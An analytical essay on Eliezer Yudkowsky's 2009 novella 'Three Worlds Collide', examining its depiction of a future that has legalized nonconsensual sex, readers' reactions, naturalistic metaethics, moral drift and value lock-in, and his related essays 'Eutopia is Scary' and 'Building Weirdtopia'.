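# Legalized nonconsensual sex in "Three Worlds Collide": moral change, the readers' reaction and the question of locking in values

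## The novella, its author and the terms of the debate

*Three Worlds Collide* is a science fiction novella about a meeting between three species with incompatible moralities. The American writer and artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published it online in 2009. An exchange of a few hundred words halfway through reveals that the story's humans, who live in peace and plenty at least five hundred years from now, have legalized nonconsensual sex. Their ship's commander cannot see why anyone ever wanted it banned. The plot does not depend on this exchange, but readers have argued about it for years, partly because of the crime involved and partly because Yudkowsky had spent that January writing essays on why even a good future would shock the people of today.

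### Publication

Yudkowsky was 29 when the story came out, going by the birth date in the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* entry. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He held no academic post, and his audience came from a blog. He had never been to college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

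That blog was Overcoming Bias, which was about the systematic mistakes human minds make. It began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The blogger nameandnature (2008), a reader at the time, knew it as the blog of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky wrote there daily from August 2007 to May 2009, and according to his own website the blog received around a quarter of a million pageviews a month. Shortly before the novella, he and Hanson had used the blog for a long debate, later a book, about how suddenly artificial intelligence might overtake everything else. Regular readers were used to strange subjects from him, but a science fiction serial was a departure.

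Yudkowsky posted a short introduction and the first of eight parts on 30 January 2009, then a part a day until 6 February. The exchange about consent comes in part four, "Interlude with the Confessor", posted on 2 February. The story later moved with his other posts to LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Overcoming Bias. A reader there who posts as MinibearRex (2013) reposted part four for a group rereading, and people were still linking to the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, in May 2026. Yudkowsky describes the story as "widely popular and widely criticized".

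### The plot

Humans in the story travel between stars through natural wormholes. A research ship follows one to a star that has just flared up, and finds that two alien species have come to look at the same flare. The Babyeaters, whose ship is there first, are crystalline creatures with art, science and a long record of peace. Each parent produces about a hundred offspring, and the adults eat nearly all of them at an age when the children can talk and beg for their lives. A child's brain keeps working for about a month inside the adult that ate it. The custom began as a way to match the population to the food supply. With their present technology the Babyeaters could have fewer children, but the killing has become the centre of their moral life, and their word for "good" literally means to eat children. They love the children they eat, and they leave their ship undefended as a gesture of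 good faith toward the humans. The novelist Peter Watts, who wrote *In Praise of Baby-Eating* while the instalments were still appearing, called theirs an "undeniably moral civilization".

The Superhappies arrive next, with technology far ahead of everyone else's. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and unhappy love among themselves, and they feel the suffering of others as their own. They see humanity much as humanity sees the Babyeaters, as a species that lets its children suffer and has theories to justify it. They propose to alter all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young become conscious, and humans would give up pain, embarrassment and romantic misery. In return, the Superhappies would take on humour and a taste for human art. As a concession to the Babyeaters, both the Superhappies and the humans would begin to bear extra infants and eat them before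 they become conscious. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the first, humanity submits and lives happily afterwards, although a great many people kill themselves beforehand. In the second, which he labelled the true one, the ship's adviser seizes command and the crew destroy a star system with fifteen billion people in it to cut the rest of humanity off from the Superhappies.

Michael Vassar, commenting on the third part, *Super Happy People*, saw a flaw in the apparent symmetry between humans' judgement of the Babyeaters and the Superhappies' judgement of humans. In his view, humans can feel drawn to the Superhappy life and may even suspect that it expresses human values better than human life does, whereas nothing about humanity tempts a Babyeater. Some other commenters said they would take the Superhappies' deal, which supports his point.

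Only two characters matter in this report. Akon, who commands the ship, is more than a hundred years old, conscientious and conventional. He admits under strain that he has gone along with his society all his life without thinking its morality through for himself. The Ship's Confessor is a hooded adviser who guards the crew's sanity and may not give orders. In part four he lowers his hood and turns out to be one of the ancients, the few people still alive who were born on Earth before star travel, some five hundred years earlier. They make up less than one in a million of the population. He is the character closest to being a contemporary of the reader. In his first life he was a violent thief and drug seller, until better-off people rescued him.

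Yudkowsky opens with a world in which "AI never worked, molecular nanotechnology never worked, biotechnology only sort-of worked". So no machine has steered human values or fixed them in place. People's beliefs about sex and consent changed in the ordinary way, as children grew up, disagreed with their parents and eventually wrote the laws. But biotechnology worked well enough to end death from old age. In real history, the people who would be most appalled by a new moral order are usually dead by the time it is complete. In the novella, some of them are still alive, and one can tell Akon what he thought.

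### Naturalistic metaethics

Yudkowsky said that he wrote the story "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics", along with other matters of rational conduct. Ethics is the study of which acts are right. Metaethics is the study of what people are doing when they call an act right, and what, if anything, makes the claim true. A naturalistic answer draws only on the world that the sciences describe, without divine commands or moral facts that exist apart from the physical world. Akon studied metaethics at sixteen. He tells the Confessor that his teachers wanted to make sure he would never let God or free-standing moral facts override his own scruples.

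In the story's version of naturalism, the human word "right" refers, roughly, to a particular, complicated standard that humans happen to be built to care about. Whether an act meets that standard is a matter of fact, and a person can be wrong about it. The Babyeater word that the translation software renders as "good" refers to a different standard, so the Babyeaters "are not asking the same question we are", as the Confessor puts it. They are no more mistaken about what is right than someone looking for even numbers is mistaken about which numbers are prime.

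Yudkowsky dramatizes two consequences of this. The first is that argument cannot settle the matter between the species. The Babyeaters compose a long, heartfelt case for eating children, arguing among other things that heavier culling speeds up evolution. It sways none of the humans, who see no hope of arguing the Babyeaters out of the practice. The second consequence is a comfort to Akon. Shaken by both alien species, he asks whether humanity took a wrong turn somewhere, and the Confessor replies that the aliens' existence is no evidence either way.

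Thom Blake, a commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, restated Yudkowsky's view to him: there is a fact about what is right "just like there's a fact about what's prime or what's baby-eating". Blake added that if we had been slightly different creatures, which he wrote as human′, we would have believed in moral facts just as firmly, but those facts would have been about something slightly different, right′.

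This complication is harmless in the case of aliens, since nobody expected them to share our standard. Descendants are a harder case because they inherit our words and, more or less, our brains. When they call something right, they may well be answering our question, perhaps with better information than we have, and then their verdict should carry some weight with us. But the standard may instead have shifted a little with each generation, until they became Blake's slightly different humans, who are correct about something that is no longer quite what we meant. They would be equally confident in both cases. The theory allows both possibilities but gives no test for telling them apart, which is why a scene in which an old man is horrified by his grandchildren's law has some use in a story about aliens.

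### Change, progress, drift and lock-in

Three terms distinguish these possibilities. *Moral change* is any lasting shift in what a society holds right or wrong, whether or not it is for the better. *Moral progress* is moral change that counts as an improvement by some stated standard. *Moral drift* is moral change that follows no standard of improvement, so the later values are merely different from the earlier ones.

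Drinking at work is a good small example, raised by one of the story's first readers. In the comments on *Interlude with the Confessor*, someone signing as Tangurena recalled starting work in the 1970s, when the hard-drinking office generation of the television series *Mad Men* was on its way out. Offices came to frown on drinking, but during the software boom of the late 1990s Tangurena found people drinking on the job again.

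Both turns were minor moral changes. Whether either was progress depends on the standard. Judged by how many people come to harm, the sober years were an improvement and the 1990s a relapse. Tangurena saw it this way, and grumbled that each generation has to learn the same painful lessons over again. Someone who cares more about the freedom of adults to run their own working day could reach the opposite conclusion. Or offices may have copied whichever companies were fashionable at the time, with little regard for harm or freedom. That would be drift, which can improve a society by luck but gives no reason to expect the improvement to last.

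Asking people who live under new values cannot settle whether the change was an improvement. In the novella's first ending, Akon, waiting for the Superhappies to alter him, reflects that the survivors will come to regret not having eaten their infants. Their regret and their happiness will be sincere, but neither will show that the alteration was an improvement, because the alteration will have produced both. The same caution applies to Akon's ease with his own society's law on consent, which he grew up with, and, up to a point, to the reader's unease, which also has a history. A claim of progress therefore needs a standard beyond what people now happen to approve of.

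*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values governs the future for a very long time and can hardly be changed. Suppose the managers of 1960, or their successors, who drank less, had been able to write their rule about drink into every employment contract for the next ten thousand years, beyond the reach of any court or parliament. That would have ended both drift and progress, and any mistake in the rule would have lasted as long as the rule did. How bad lock-in would be depends heavily on what moral change is usually like. If it is mostly progress, lock-in throws away nearly everything worth having from the future. If it is mostly drift, people with decent values have at least some reason to want them locked in before they change. The ancients in the story faced a version of this choice when the law on consent changed, and they came close to overthrowing the government over it.

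### The puzzle

Yudkowsky gives the reader many reasons to think well of this future humanity, and nothing in the story suggests that its people are cruel or stupid. They have lived without war for centuries. Several of the crew are physically sick when they learn how Babyeater children die, and two announce that they will leave human society rather than let the deaths continue. The Confessor, who remembers a much crueller Earth, calls Akon's generation "the beautiful and shining children" and tells him that this is the world people like himself suffered for. But the Confessor is also sure that most of them would get used to the deaths of alien children once they had worked out what a rescue would require of them. Akon is just as sure that he is wrong.

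They have nonetheless legalized something that most readers count among the worst things one person can do to another, and Akon has to keep himself from smiling at the idea that it could ever have caused a disaster. One commenter on part four took the detail as an example of a human value that has already changed, and thought readers were supposed to find it abhorrent. That seems a fair reading, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty. If these people are as good as they appear, either the law is not what it sounds like or a good society can have a terrible law without noticing. A reader who decides they are not good has to explain why one law should outweigh everything else about them, and how anyone living in such a society, including ours, would find out that it was not good.

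## What the story says about consent and its law

Almost everything readers learn about the law comes from one private talk between Akon and the Confessor in part four, and the law takes up only a small share of that talk. MinibearRex's one-sentence summary for the group rereading describes Akon receiving "a history lesson" and omits the law. Yudkowsky uses the law as an example to support a point about who should govern.

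### The conversation before the law comes up

After the Superhappies ask the crew what humanity means to do about its suffering, Akon withdraws to his quarters with the Confessor. He is exhausted but refuses even caffeine, because "it might reorder his priorities". The line is a small joke, but it also shows how warily these people watch their own values. Akon worries that a stimulant might change what he cares about, yet he is not at all worried by the far larger change his society has made in its sexual law.

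Akon asks whether humanity took a wrong path. The Confessor says he has often wondered the same thing, since history had so many branching points that people are unlikely to have chosen right at every one. He adds that he may be the person on the ship least able to judge. Akon's doubt is about pain. He can no longer see why humans only partially numb a ten-year-old's broken finger. The Confessor asks whether he would prefer a life free of pain and sorrow, with sex all day long, and Akon says not really. "You have judged," the Confessor answers. "What else is there?" That answer may be enough for one man deciding what he thinks of aliens, but it doesn't help when two humans judge differently, as Akon and the Confessor are about to.

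Akon works out the Confessor's age from an earlier remark, assumes he witnessed great debates, and asks which side he argued when humanity first considered abolishing pain. The Confessor laughs, because he was a violent thief at the time and nobody asked his opinion. He then describes Earth's recovery as having no heroes and no turning point. He cites an old saying that someone with one bee sting will pay a lot for a remedy, but someone with five sees less point in removing one. The old world had so many evils that its charity, spread over ten thousand urgent causes, never seemed to make progress. Then wars and hunger grew rarer, the economy kept growing, and donors had more to give to fewer causes. Eventually, whenever something threatened to go badly wrong, the whole planet turned to deal with it. The Confessor will not call this path mistaken, but he is talking about war, hunger and neglect,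 and the law has not yet come up, so his approval cannot count as a verdict on it.

Akon admits that he cannot imagine the old world. He once tried to read what survives of its internet, the "pre-Dawn Net", and could not bear it. He suggests that the Confessor, who has lived through real emergencies, should tell the crew how to deal with the aliens. The Confessor refuses, saying that the decisions now belong to Akon's generation. He says the ancients cannot lead because they remember too much disaster and have grown too cautious. As an example, he asks whether Akon knows that nonconsensual sex was once illegal.

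### The exchange about the law

Akon is not sure whether to smile or grimace. He knows the old law as "the Prohibition", which will remind readers of the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, now widely seen as a well-meant failure. He places it in the first century before the Net and expects everyone was glad to see it go. But laws against rape are far older than that, and on the Confessor's account the repeal came when people who remembered the ancient world had children old enough to legislate. Perhaps Akon has confused the two prohibitions. The Confessor tells him he needs a history refresher, though only "at some suitably abstract level", presumably because Akon could not stand the details.

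Akon pities people who lived when nonconsensual sex was illegal for their boring sex lives. He pictures a man teasing a woman and leading her on, knowing he was safe because she couldn't "take matters into her own hands" if he went too far. Akon imagines the woman as the one who uses force, and the man's risk as most of the fun. He does not seem to consider that men might force women, or that anyone wanted the old law for that reason.

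The Confessor then tells Akon something that is not public knowledge. The people who remembered the ancient world, who still held a large share of the capital and had great influence on grant committees, came close to trying to overthrow the government. "When our children legalized rape," he says, "we thought that the Future had gone wrong." Yudkowsky has the Confessor begin with "nonconsensual sex", the phrase Akon uses throughout the conversation, and switch to "rape" when he describes how the ancients saw the matter. Anyone who reads the law as mild has to explain why a man who knew both worlds used that word for it. He may only be reporting how it looked to his generation at the time, but he does not retract the word.

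Akon, open-mouthed, asks the Confessor, "You were that prude?" The Confessor says that no words could explain it, but that "it wasn't prudery. It was a memory of disaster." Trying not to smile, Akon tries to imagine what disaster "too much nonconsensual sex" could have caused, as if it were harmless in moderation. The Confessor gives a somewhat pained laugh and tells him to give up, since nobody can imagine it without personal experience.

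Akon next asks how much the ancients lost in the legislative prediction markets. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of how likely the event is. People in the novella also use these bets to show that a warning is serious. When the crew later have to tell a whole star system that it is about to die, they bet nearly everything they own that it will happen. From Akon's point of view, if the ancients truly expected something dreadful, they would have bet on it, and they must have lost, since he has never heard of anything dreadful happening. The Confessor freezes for a moment, then says only that Akon would never understand, without saying whether the ancients placed any bets or disputing that they would have lost them.

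The ancients' lost bets are the closest the novella comes to evidence of how the law turned out, but they are weak evidence. A bet has to be on an outcome that somebody can check afterwards, such as a rise in injuries or suicides. If the ancients bet on such a rise and lost, it did not occur. But if they objected that the act wrongs the person it is done to, no bet could have settled whether they were right. And if people had stopped regarding what happened to them as an injury, nobody would have counted it as one.

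Each man's world contains something the other cannot stand. Akon could not get through the written records of an age the Confessor lived in, and the Confessor's generation nearly went to war over a law Akon finds funny. Even now, the Confessor says, the ancients are "trying not to be too shocked". But the Confessor has lived in both worlds and lacks only the words to explain one to people from the other, whereas Akon has known only his own. Akon is left with a gut feeling of "wrongness" about the old man, and agrees that he must never make decisions for humankind, which their society's rules already forbid.

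A few minutes later, the Confessor talks about how people get used to horrors. He recalls watching all four of his grandparents wither away without protesting, because he thought it was normal. Akon may be cheerful about the law for the same reason, though neither man applies the point to it.

### Hints elsewhere in the story

In the third part, *The Super Happy People*, Akon worries before his first conversation with the aliens that he has not checked his lipstick in three hours, which fits the reversed roles in his picture of flirting. He soon realises that the Superhappies talk by having sex, and that one of them is probably making love to an image of him to hold the conversation. "I've just been cyber-raped," he thinks, and then corrects himself, because it is still going on. He has the word, then, and uses it with something like dismay, although the passage is comic. One commenter on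 *The Super Happy People* replied that only a kind of copy of Akon was involved, and that the copy was consenting. When the same idea crosses Akon's mind in part five, he only wonders about it.

In that first meeting he also tells the aliens that the crew cannot leave the Babyeaters alone because the children do not share their parents' choice and are "unwilling victims". Unwillingness clearly matters to him when children are being eaten alive, but it is harder to tell whether it matters to him in sex.

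In the last part of the story, the crew have blown up the star and have nine minutes to live. They joke about which goods would hold their value in so short a market, and someone suggests sex. The Lord Pilot, one of the ship's officers, replies that the price might drop "if everyone's suddenly willing". The joke implies that on an ordinary day not everyone is willing, and that this limits how much sex people can have. That is hard to reconcile with a society where anyone may take sex from anyone else. It is only one line of gallows humour, but no ancient prompted the Pilot to say it, and he isn't recounting history that he could get wrong.

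The Lady Sensory, who runs the ship's sensors, then says that nothing they do now will have consequences, so she no longer has to play a role. She tells the Pilot she often thought how wonderful it would be to kick him very hard in the testicles, but finds she doesn't want to. He gropes her breast before anyone can react and cheerfully announces that he is just as much of a pervert as he thought. She knees him in the groin, hard enough to drop him to the floor but not hard enough to require medical attention. Another officer asks whether they could please die with some dignity.

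The Pilot calls himself a pervert for touching her, and he speaks as if the end of the world had finally shown him what he was like. Something other than the law may have held him back until then, such as manners or the fear of being kneed. She responds with force, and nobody thinks she has to justify it. So these people still object to unwelcome touching, and the person touched is allowed to hit back. But nobody speaks of a crime, and Yudkowsky plays the scene as slapstick. A reader could take it for the kind of rough game Akon described, with the sexes reversed. The characters also have only nine minutes to live, so the scene is weak evidence of how they normally behave.

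In the same conversation the Confessor tells the others that at seventeen he raped and murdered a girl, and that he enjoyed it. So when he told Akon that nobody could imagine the disaster without personal experience, he was speaking as a perpetrator, though a reader might have supposed that he had been a victim or had known one. The nonconsensual sex he remembers involved a killing. His shipmates hear him out in silence, and then the engineer points out that they have all just killed fifteen billion people. The Confessor thinks that nobody in modern humanity would regard his younger self as anything but a poor, abused victim. People may be merciful, or they may be no better than Akon at imagining what he did.

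### What rests on whose word

The law is described only in dialogue, never by the narrator. In part four the narration stays close to Akon and mostly reports the two men's states of mind, such as Akon's effort not to smile or the pain in the Confessor's laugh. The law's existence still seems certain enough, since a man who hated it and a man who takes it for granted both refer to it.

The other claims have weaker support. Akon assumes that everyone welcomed the repeal and that no disaster followed. The Confessor immediately contradicts the first assumption but doesn't dispute the second. No character says that the ancients were wrong about the law. The Confessor says that they "thought" the future had gone wrong and that people like him are too cautious to lead. This suggests that he has changed his mind, or at least stopped trusting his own judgment, but he doesn't say that the law is good.

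Yudkowsky also leaves out most of what a reader would need in order to judge the law:

- **What it permits.** "Nonconsensual" could cover anything from acting without asking first to carrying on after a clear no.
- **Whether force is allowed**, and whether the other person may resist or leave. These people dislike violence in general. In part two the Confessor steps in after a single slap, and in part seven an angry official threatens to have the crew tickled until the last sun grows cold. Neither scene has to do with sex.
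- **Whether anyone suffers.** Apart from Akon's passing thought about the aliens, no character describes being on the receiving end. The only two people who discuss the law are men.
- **Whom it covers.** Akon mentions that at sixteen he was still in "the children's world", so the young may live under separate rules, but nobody says so.
- **How and why it passed.** The Confessor says that "our children" did it. Readers never hear what arguments its supporters made, or how often anyone now does what it allows.

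Yudkowsky added a note to the end of part four saying that in real life, continuing after a "no" is rape and that society is right to treat it as a crime, but the note does not fill any of these gaps.

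## The argument that a better future would shock us

Three weeks before he posted the exchange about consent, Yudkowsky published *Eutopia is Scary* (12 January 2009), an essay in which he argued for putting something like it into a story. "Eutopia", from the Greek for "good place", is his word for a future that really is good, in contrast to the utopias of literature, which he finds reassuring and dull. He thinks a eutopia would frighten people from our time because it would be better than what they knew.

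### Benjamin Franklin in our time

Yudkowsky asks the reader to pick up someone intelligent from the eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin for instance, and drop him into the early twenty-first. The argument goes in three steps:

1. Our time would amaze, disgust and frighten Franklin.
2. Our time is nevertheless better than his, and Franklin is probably forward-looking enough to agree.
3. We stand to a better future roughly as Franklin stands to the present, so that future should disturb us too, if we arrived without time to get used to it.

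Nobody can check the claim about Franklin directly, so Yudkowsky considers how the past looks to us. Films from the 1940s and 1950s seem more alien to him than recent films set centuries ahead or in other universes. In a film from 1950 a man may slap a woman, which doesn't happen much in *The Lord of the Rings*. Further back, sixteenth-century crowds burned cats for entertainment. He anticipates the objection that these examples show the past disturbing us, not the future disturbing anyone, and answers it with an older idea of his. *[SEQ RERUN] Why is the Future So Absurd?* summarizes his 2007 essay, which blamed hindsight for making history look like a series of steps towards the normality of the present. Changes that look to us like absurd arrangements giving way to normal ones, such as women gaining the vote, would look to Franklin like the reverse.

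Yudkowsky means that the good outcomes themselves would disturb us. He also rules out two more familiar kinds of story, the utopia with a dark secret and the good end reached by evil means. If the novella follows the essay, the law on consent has to be one of the things Akon's world got right, not a flaw in an otherwise admirable world or a harm its people accepted to get peace.

### Whether the premises hold

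Yudkowsky presumably chose Franklin, a clever and open-minded man, because if he would recoil, so would nearly everyone else. But Franklin is also known for wishing he could be preserved in Madeira wine and revived to see the future, and a commenter on *Eutopia is Scary* guessed that the present would shock him less than it shocks three quarters of the people now living in it. If that is right, the argument still stands for most of Franklin's contemporaries, but the amount of shock depends on the visitor as well as the place. Another reader doubted that anyone would be so shocked, and cited Darwin's account of how quickly some islanders took to the European life of his day.

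Holden Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, agrees that much about the present would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but he thinks that a person who lived through all 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about it. Yudkowsky makes a similar allowance when he specifies a visitor who has had no time to adapt. This fits the novella badly because the ancients, unlike Franklin, lived through every year of the change and still came close to revolt. Either they are unusually stubborn, or something other than unfamiliarity is bothering them.

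A more serious gap in the argument is that Franklin could be shocked by our time, and our time could be better than his, without the improvements being what shocked him. He might be disgusted to see women in the Senate and frightened by nuclear weapons, and few people would count both as progress. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary*, a 2013 reposting of the essay for group discussion, came close to this point, writing that parts of our world have gone right and parts have gone horribly wrong, and that calling the whole thing "going right" throws most of that information away. By the same reasoning, Akon's society could be much better than ours overall while its law on consent was one of its horrors. The Franklin argument gives no way to tell which of a good society's customs are the good ones.

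Some changes may shock people without being better or worse. In the 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a mother lets a man she met only hours earlier look after her son for the day. One of the essay's first readers remarked that audiences now can think only of child molesters. Parents today may be wiser, or only more afraid. Our shock at the film, like the shock a visitor from 1951 would feel at our caution, shows only that the norm has changed.

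The commenter who objected to the phrase "going right" also wanted a subscript on "right" to show whose standard was meant. Yudkowsky's answer is that he expects Franklin himself to agree that life has improved. Another reader's medieval peasant, sent back to ancient Rome, would also find both comfort and horror in its public baths and many gods, so finding both in a later society doesn't show that it is better. The visitor's own agreement is better evidence, but the novella never provides it for the law allowing nonconsensual sex, because the Confessor's praise of Akon's world doesn't cover that law.

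### How much a shock can prove

Yudkowsky warned readers against treating shock as evidence of improvement. He wrote that nobody can build a good future by asking how to scare themselves, because the vast majority of possible changes lead towards disorder and very few discomforts come from things getting better. He called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs.

An invented example shows how far apart the two claims are. Suppose that 10% of the possible changes to a society are improvements, that 80% of those improvements would shock us, and that 90% of the other changes would shock us as well. Then out of 1,000 changes, 100 are improvements, and 80 of these are shocking. Of the other 900, 810 are shocking. That makes 890 shocking changes, of which 80 are improvements:

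P(improvement | shock) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.89 ≈ 9%

Yudkowsky's thesis holds in this example, since most improvements shock us. Yet learning that a change is shocking slightly lowers the chance that it is an improvement, from 10% to about 9%. Of the 110 changes that don't shock us, 20 are improvements, or about 18%. Shock would count in a change's favour only if improvements shocked us more often than other changes do, and Yudkowsky gives no reason to think so. Even if only 40% of the other changes shocked us, only about 18% of shocking changes would be improvements.

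The starting figure matters much more than the rates of shock. The 10% is for changes picked at random, which isn't how societies choose their laws. Suppose that Akon's people, who have ended war and look after one another, get 70% of their reforms right. With the original rates of shock, about 67% of their reforms that shock us would be improvements. Readers who give the law the benefit of the doubt probably reason in a similar way. They trust the people who passed it, so their own horror hardly changes their conclusion. But that trust comes from the rest of the novella, and a reader could just as well think less of the people because of the law. The calculation also treats all shocks alike, though a reform that looks to us like a grave crime is surely less likely to be an improvement than one that looks like bad manners.

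The Franklin argument supports the modest conclusion that if someone describes a distant future and nothing in it bothers us, we should suspect them of flattering us. That is useful advice for a novelist, but it doesn't help us decide whether any particular thing that bothers us is good.

### Utopia, dystopia and weirdtopia

Later the same day Yudkowsky turned the idea into a writing exercise in *Building Weirdtopia* (2009). He observed that imagining a utopia or a dystopia leaves a writer's moral views unchanged. A libertarian would like to live in a world of free enterprise and hate to live in one of stifling regulation, but imagining either leaves him feeling that he was right all along. Yudkowsky suggested also describing a "weirdtopia", a society that is arguably better than ours but strange and uncomfortable to us.

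His worked example is the public understanding of science. In the utopia, everyone over the age of nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and the public treats great scientists like rock stars. In the dystopia, people find science boring or possibly treasonous. In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret to avoid spoiling the surprises. They surround joint research with fearsome initiation rituals, because otherwise nobody would feel they had really learned a secret of the universe. A stranger may know only very basic science but will have personally made revolutionary discoveries in it, though people can't compare notes.

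He warned that not every moral feeling we have is wrong, that it is sometimes better to be right than to be new, and that plenty of ideas that fit the pattern are bad. He wrote that someone who only wants to write science fiction can put down anything that isn't obvious. But someone working on "fun theory", his term for the study of what would make life worth living in a really good future, has to find a weirdtopia that is at least arguably better than the utopia it is compared with.

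He then listed five more subjects, including sex, and described a utopia and a dystopia for each, based on the views he held before trying the exercise. In the sexual utopia, there is no jealousy, no embarrassment about what arouses people, complete equality between the sexes, and tolerance and respect for everybody. Everyone is bisexual, has several partners and enjoys either the dominant or the submissive role. Sex in public bothers people no more than eating in public, as long as the participants clean up after themselves. In the dystopia, one woman in ten has never had an orgasm, states pass laws against gay marriage, and prostitution is illegal. One reader pointed out that this dystopia, like most of the others, resembles the real world of 2009. He left the "Weirdtopia" entry blank for readers to fill in.

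Many readers tried to imagine such a future. One, called Joe, described a society in which an era of total acceptance had taken all the fun out of sex, so people demanded a strict morality police. Everyone is now expected to seek out thrills and to help punish anyone caught seeking them. Yudkowsky gave credit to this and a few other suggestions, but he thought most of the rest were ordinary utopias or dystopias, or science fiction that was weird without being better in any way relevant to fun theory. He said it takes more work to make a strange society strangely appealing. Joe's society sounds tiresome to live in, but readers can easily see that it offers its inhabitants the excitement of the forbidden.

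### The world Yudkowsky kept to himself

Yudkowsky had already tried the exercise at length. He had wanted to write a story set in a eutopia, but felt something like revulsion at building a world that suited him and perhaps nobody else. So he set out to invent a better world in which he would be as out of place as Franklin would be in ours. He started with an absurd idea, based on a corny pun, about what someone sees on waking from cryonic suspension (freezing after death in the hope of later revival). Then he added any arguably good idea that offended him, but never deliberately made the world worse. One of these ideas was to keep science secret, which offended him because he loved the idea of science as knowledge that belongs to everyone. In the comments, he confirmed a reader's guess that the world also brought back delays in travel and communication, so that distant places would feel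 distant again.

He wrote that these offensive ideas together worked better, in his imagination, than anything he had ever proposed seriously. He came to see his serious proposals as designed to look sober and safe, with everything voluntary, clearly marked exits, and nothing to alarm nervous people. The new world attracted him so strongly that he had to make an effort to resist it. He started to think that abolishing textbooks might be a good idea, and that competing with other people might be a respectable motive. Then he wrote that he had begun to worry about "peace, democracy, market economies, and con—", and stopped, saying he had better not finish the sentence.

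Many readers who know the novella will complete the word as "consent". Yudkowsky left it unfinished, so this is an inference, but a reasonable one. The novella's law appeared three weeks later. He had just listed "everything voluntary" among the features of his old, timid proposals. And in one of the utopias in *Building Weirdtopia*, which he said recorded the views he had started with, powerful AIs hurt only people who ask for it, sign an informed consent form and click "Yes" three times. He seems to be making fun of the form. But "contracts" or "constitutions" would fit just as well in a list with democracy and market economies.

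His next sentence is more relevant to the novella than the missing letters are. He wondered whether his old vision was good news mainly for people in constant danger of death or lasting injury, and suited people with less to fear less well. Applied to sex, this is the closest either essay comes to an argument for Akon's law. Rape is terrible partly because of the danger that comes with it, so people who could not be lastingly harmed would have less reason for strict rules. But this argument addresses only the part of the wrong that comes from danger. Going ahead after someone says no also wrongs her by disregarding her refusal, whether or not she is hurt.

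Readers of *Eutopia is Scary* disagreed about how much choice itself matters. One argued that a future isn't scary if people can always pick a safe and comforting option, and that if they can't, it is an authoritarian dystopia, however good the rest of it is. Another thought a utopia might be far less free than most people imagine. He reasoned that if freedom is valuable only for its results, there is little point in letting someone make a choice that can be proven to turn out badly by their own standards. That argument supports overruling people for their own good, but it wouldn't cover the law as Akon describes it, which lets one person overrule another for her own pleasure without having to know what is good for him.

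Robin Hanson, who ran the blog with Yudkowsky, told him to treat his attraction to this offensive world as evidence against the feelings it offended, and said he would have encouraged him to write the story. "I did and I did," Yudkowsky replied. But in the essay he had also suspected that a world that fits one person too well becomes a trap. If that happened here, he had set out to build a world that would make him uncomfortable but had built one to his own taste, and its appeal to him is little evidence of whether anyone else should want it. He had not published a story that gave more than a glimpse of the setting, and was still debating whether he dared to.

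### A reader who changed his mind

Yudkowsky challenged his commenters to describe a better world in which they would be out of place. One reader's best guess was a world without sexual fidelity, perhaps because people would remove their own capacity for jealousy. He wrote that he would be disgusted and afraid if he were frozen, revived and told that polyamory (having several partners with everyone's knowledge) was now the norm. In his view, the kind of love he had hoped for would be effectively dead. He admitted that some polyamorous people he knew of seemed very happy.

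He later came back to the thread, amused at his past self. He was now polyamorous and thought it was wonderful. Another commenter called this a perfect illustration of the essay, because in less than two years, and without being frozen, he had come to prefer something that had disgusted and frightened him.

The convert's account shows how badly people can predict their own reactions, and it supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that disgust at a future custom may be shallow. It is much weaker evidence that the custom is better. The convert said he had been practising it for only a couple of months, and he wondered whether his explanation was just the most flattering story his brain could put together, though he said in a later reply that things were going rather well. Readers whose dread never lifted had no reason to return and report it. Someone else in the same thread described losing a girlfriend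 who had been openly polyamorous for more than seven years, after she became jealous and would not admit it.

He also never got the future he had dreaded, in which polyamory was the norm and his kind of love was dead. Instead, he came to enjoy polyamory as an option he had chosen and could drop again. Karnofsky makes a related point about Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where casual sex is effectively compulsory. He writes that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but those who want to be monogamous generally face no pressure to stop, and he thinks the changes have been more good than bad. Many changes that sound terrible when we imagine everyone making them turn out better when people can choose differently. Individual choice can't soften a law that permits nonconsensual sex in this way, at least if the law allows people to override a refusal, because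 the person who refused did not choose the sex.

### Taboo-breaking and the passage

One commenter on *Eutopia is Scary* described a lazy way to do the exercise, in which a writer takes a strong taboo, imagines a society without it and adds a merit or two. His example was a world that had dropped all our assumptions about childhood, which he called an easy gross-out. He proposed that merely poking at taboos was a fourth, useless direction alongside utopia, dystopia and weirdtopia, and named it "modernarttopia". He thought good suggestions should violate something that the public doesn't even know is a taboo.

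Yudkowsky replied "Well put" but thought the claim slightly too strong. He said that even a well-known taboo is fair game if the way a writer breaks it surprises readers and there is an equally surprising "fun-theoretical reason" for it, meaning that it makes life better in a way they didn't expect.

That exchange took place within weeks of the novella, and it is fair to judge the novella by it because Yudkowsky called the consent law "a pretty complicated Weirdtopia premise" in the comments on *Interlude with the Confessor*. The taboo is extremely well known, but the violation is still surprising, mostly because it comes up as a piece of half-remembered history that Akon finds funny.

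The reason is harder to find. Akon says that sex must have been boring when a man could flirt and tease in perfect safety. This is the right kind of reason: as with Joe's morality police, risk brings back an excitement that safety had removed. But people who enjoy that risk can agree to it beforehand. Yudkowsky's own note at the end of part four mentions couples who agree that another word, rather than "no", will mean stop. They get Akon's excitement without exposing anyone who hasn't agreed to the risk. The novella needed a surprising reason why a society would gain from imposing that risk on people who don't want it, and it gives none. Yudkowsky more or less conceded this when he said that the premise had many implications and that readers would see none of them in the story.

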